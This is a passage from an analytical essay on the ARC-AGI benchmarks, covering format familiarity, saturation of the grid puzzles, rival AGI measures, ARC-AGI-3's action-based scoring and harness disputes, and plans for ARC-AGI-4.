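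Beger and colleagues roughly measured the effect by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each public evaluation set.

| | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The model lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and between 6 and 10 on ARC-AGI-2. This was a preliminary test of one model, and unusual symbols may be harder to read. But the model solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never practised on, so familiarity with the format can't explain its whole score.

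Scores on the two versions suggest that knowing the format is not enough to solve the puzzles. The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grids, colours and digits.

The overfitting undermines the scores less than it undermines the argument for the premise, which relied on comparable priors. ARC Prize now says that AI reasoning is tied to a model's existing knowledge, and that this knowledge includes ARC puzzles. Two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts of practice to reach it, and the score doesn't reflect that difference.

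### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

Vahdati and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task in ARC Prize's human testing, and that about three quarters of those who tried a given task solved it. ARC Prize's human score of 100% is for the panel collectively, so a model could beat the average person without reaching it.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
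| April 2025 | o3, as released | under 3% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's solver | 54% | $31 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 competition with an adapted model of 4 billion parameters. According to the survey, the team needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles for training, so even the low-cost score in the table required extensive practice.

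In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering could get competition entries to the required accuracy, but that doing so efficiently still needed new science. The target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) was 85% within strict computing limits. The best competition score was 91.25% in December, so any new science needed had arrived within a year.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now both close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table from June to November 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

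In the ARC Prize Foundation's tests in July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but under 8% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. A model could therefore nearly master the grids and still be very poor at working out an unfamiliar game. This suggests that a high score on the grids doesn't show that a model learns as efficiently as people do, which is what ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires.

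Although the benchmark is now saturated, its earlier scores show that models got better at inferring and applying new rules. Greater familiarity with the puzzles would not alone explain a rise from 3% to 95% on hidden tasks. But the premise is about efficiency, and the scores can compare efficiency only between systems that start from similar knowledge, such as two small networks trained from scratch. They can't show that GPT-6.2 learns as efficiently as a person unless we know roughly how many similar puzzles it had already seen.

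## Whether ARC-AGI measures something that no other benchmark does

The third premise of ARC Prize's argument is that no other benchmark tracks general intelligence. Whether that is true depends on the definition of general intelligence, and the other main definitions of AGI have measures too.

### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that fits this definition well. It consists of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert 48% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December.

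*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI by breadth, as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities, including knowledge, maths, memory and on-the-spot reasoning, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated this at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

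Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly present their score as a measure of how close AI is to AGI. OpenAI presents GDPval more modestly, as a measure of useful work, and METR's time horizon measures autonomy, mostly on software tasks. Still, the Hendrycks score is enough to make ARC Prize's claim false for anyone who doesn't share ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence.

A defender could reply that much of the ten-part score rewards stored knowledge, which Chollet's definition discounts. A developer can raise the knowledge part by training on more text. But GPT-5 also scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and grid puzzles can't show that weakness because a puzzle that takes a few minutes doesn't require such memories.

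Even by ARC Prize's own definition, "only" is too strong. ConceptARC and PotARCin also test whether a system can learn a rule from a few examples, and they check more thoroughly than ARC-AGI whether it has learned the rule. Both build on Chollet's puzzles, so one might count them as part of the ARC family. The claim would then be that the best tests of this ability all descend from ARC, which is much easier to defend.

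### Agreement with other benchmarks

ARC-AGI could also be unique in a statistical sense, if its scores provided information that other scores didn't. They clearly did during the years when ARC-AGI scores stayed flat, but the case has been weaker since o3, which also improved sharply on maths and programming tests.

Models that do well on one AI benchmark generally do well on others. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index by treating each score as the result of a single underlying ability and the difficulty of the test. In November 2025 it found that one factor explained much of the variation between models, while a second mostly set Anthropic's Claude models apart. ARC-AGI could still be an exception, and there are signs that it adds information other benchmarks don't. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*,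 notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third on the broad index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 95% to 90%.

The newest version also differs from the older ones. From June to November 2026, ARC Prize listed 19 models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2's grids and ARC-AGI-3's games. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). But models with similar scores on the grids can have very different scores on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Some of that gap may come from different test set-ups, which turned out to affect scores a great deal.

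### The games

ARC Prize's best argument for "only" is that its benchmark shows gaps that other tests miss, and ARC-AGI-3 is the best version for testing that argument. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), makes a similar claim, describing the games as the only unsaturated benchmark of "general agentic intelligence" that the Foundation knew of as of March 2026.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

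ARC Prize set up its own small game studio to make these games. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that random button-pressing would almost never get past the tutorials. The finished set has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. The hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and work differently.

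Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. People can solve 100% of the games in that sense. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

### Scoring by actions

A model's score depends on how few actions it needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize divides this baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it took 100, it would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops models at five times the baseline to save money.

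Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. A model clears the first in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, and fails the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and the weights run from 1 to 5, so its score for the game is:

> (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ 15 = 11.25%

The model has cleared three of the five levels and scores 11%. A model that cleared only the tutorial of every such game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore understate what a model can do, although a model that scores below 1% has still made almost no progress.

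This measure is closer to Chollet's definition than the grid scores are, because it counts the experience a player needs within the game. But it ignores experience from training, so comparing systems with different backgrounds remains a problem.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard, and its own results below are for the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Set-up | Score |
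|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
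| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models tested at launch. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the Foundation reviewed 160 of their games and traced the low scores to three recurring kinds of error.

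GPT-5.6 Sol's result in July is the best example of ARC-AGI revealing a gap that other tests missed. The model scored 7.8% on small puzzle games that ordinary people can finish in minutes. It had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the game Pokémon FireRed, which gave little reason to expect such a low score. OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by the result and looked into it.

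It found that much of the trouble came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

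OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of dropping part of it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

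OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the easier public games, so The Decoder's report that it beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is misleading. Under the same official harness, Sol had scored almost twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones.

The rerun weakens ARC Prize's best case. Part of what looked like a lack of intelligence in Sol was a lack of memory caused by the test. With its memory restored, Sol still scored below the average human tester by OpenAI's own estimate, so a gap remained in July, though a much smaller one than 7.8% suggested.

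Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Even its Standard score of 62.7% on the harder games was higher than OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score on the easier ones.

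### Which harness is the fair test

By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended.

This was a change of policy. At launch, ARC Prize had said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". It had evidence that scores obtained with harnesses could be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. In a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. A good harness may contain a strategy that its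 designers worked out, in which case part of the score reflects their work rather than the model's.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues at Impossible Research, shows how much a harness can raise a model's score. Their system makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. With this system, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% under the official harness. The team reran games that had gone badly and kept the higher score, which raised the result but hardly accounts for an 82-point difference.

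OpenAI's two settings are different, since they contain no advice about puzzle games and ChatGPT uses them every day. A person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would also do badly. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he said that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but was fine as long as the company reported the settings and the cost.

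He was right about parity. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the Foundation released on 4 December. Under the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. In ARC Prize's table of best results, GPT-6.2 leads with 100%, and the other two score 97.7% and 97.5%. Which company leads therefore depends on the harness.

The choice of harness also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many outlets, including her own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra's score used the Provider Adapter. She also highlights the most surprising row in ARC Prize's results, in which Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. For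 this model, remembering the game seems to have mattered much more than thinking longer about each move.

The adapter is the fairer test of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because people use their own memory when they play, and customers use the model with its memory too. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, though it may favour models that happen to write good notes. ARC Prize is sensible to publish both, but this means ARC-AGI-3 no longer produces a single result.

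Models are also starting to do work that once required a harness. ARC Prize predicted at launch that the best ideas from outside harnesses would be built into the models, as had happened when step-by-step prompting led to o1. Astra tends to write a game's rules in symbols, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues had to impose on Sol from outside.

Systems built for the games have also done well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system that runs offline. It scored 72.6%, slightly more than GPT-6.2's Standard score, though on a different set of hidden games. A system can score highly on the games, as the tiny networks did on the grids, without being good at much else.

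### ARC-AGI-4 and the remaining gap

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI", arguing that the evidence showed neither open-ended invention nor superiority at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize called the result a step change but, Buntz reports, said it was not proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic.

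Faisal writes that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. The test is meant to target the "invention gap" with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

ARC Prize first said that AI lacked reasoning, then exploration and goal-setting, and now invention. It has named each new missing ability after AI acquired the last, which can look like moving the goalposts. During the preview of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted by The Decoder). The gap on those games has since closed, and ARC Prize still says that we do not have AGI.

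ARC Prize answers that the series was always meant to work this way. Its goal is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, which ARC Prize calls "definitionally a moving target" in the technical report. ARC Prize (2025) had already written in January of that year, before releasing the second version, that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap between people and AI towards zero. The preview line is also consistent with this, because it states that a gap rules out AGI but doesn't imply that closing one will bring it about.

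The charge of bad faith therefore fails, but the defence creates a problem for the claim that ARC-AGI measures progress, because the versions share no common scale. A model that goes from 95% on ARC-AGI-2 to 8% on ARC-AGI-3 has not moved away from AGI, and neither score shows how much of the gap is left. The best evidence that the gap is shrinking is how long each version lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 scored 87.5%, ARC-AGI-2 about eleven months before a model reached a similar level, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months before Astra scored 99.9%. This pattern fits ARC Prize's account well, but it would look much the same if AI were simply improving faster at everything, or if companies had started to prepare for each new version sooner.

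The earlier versions of ARC-AGI used tasks that ordinary people can do, unlike the expert exams that ARC Prize calls "PhD++". Whether ARC-AGI-4 does the same will depend on what "invention" means. Ordinary people can have new ideas, as when a child makes up a game. But if "invention" means the kind of discovery that few people ever make, the new test will measure a gap between AI and exceptional humans, like the benchmarks that ARC Prize used to criticize.
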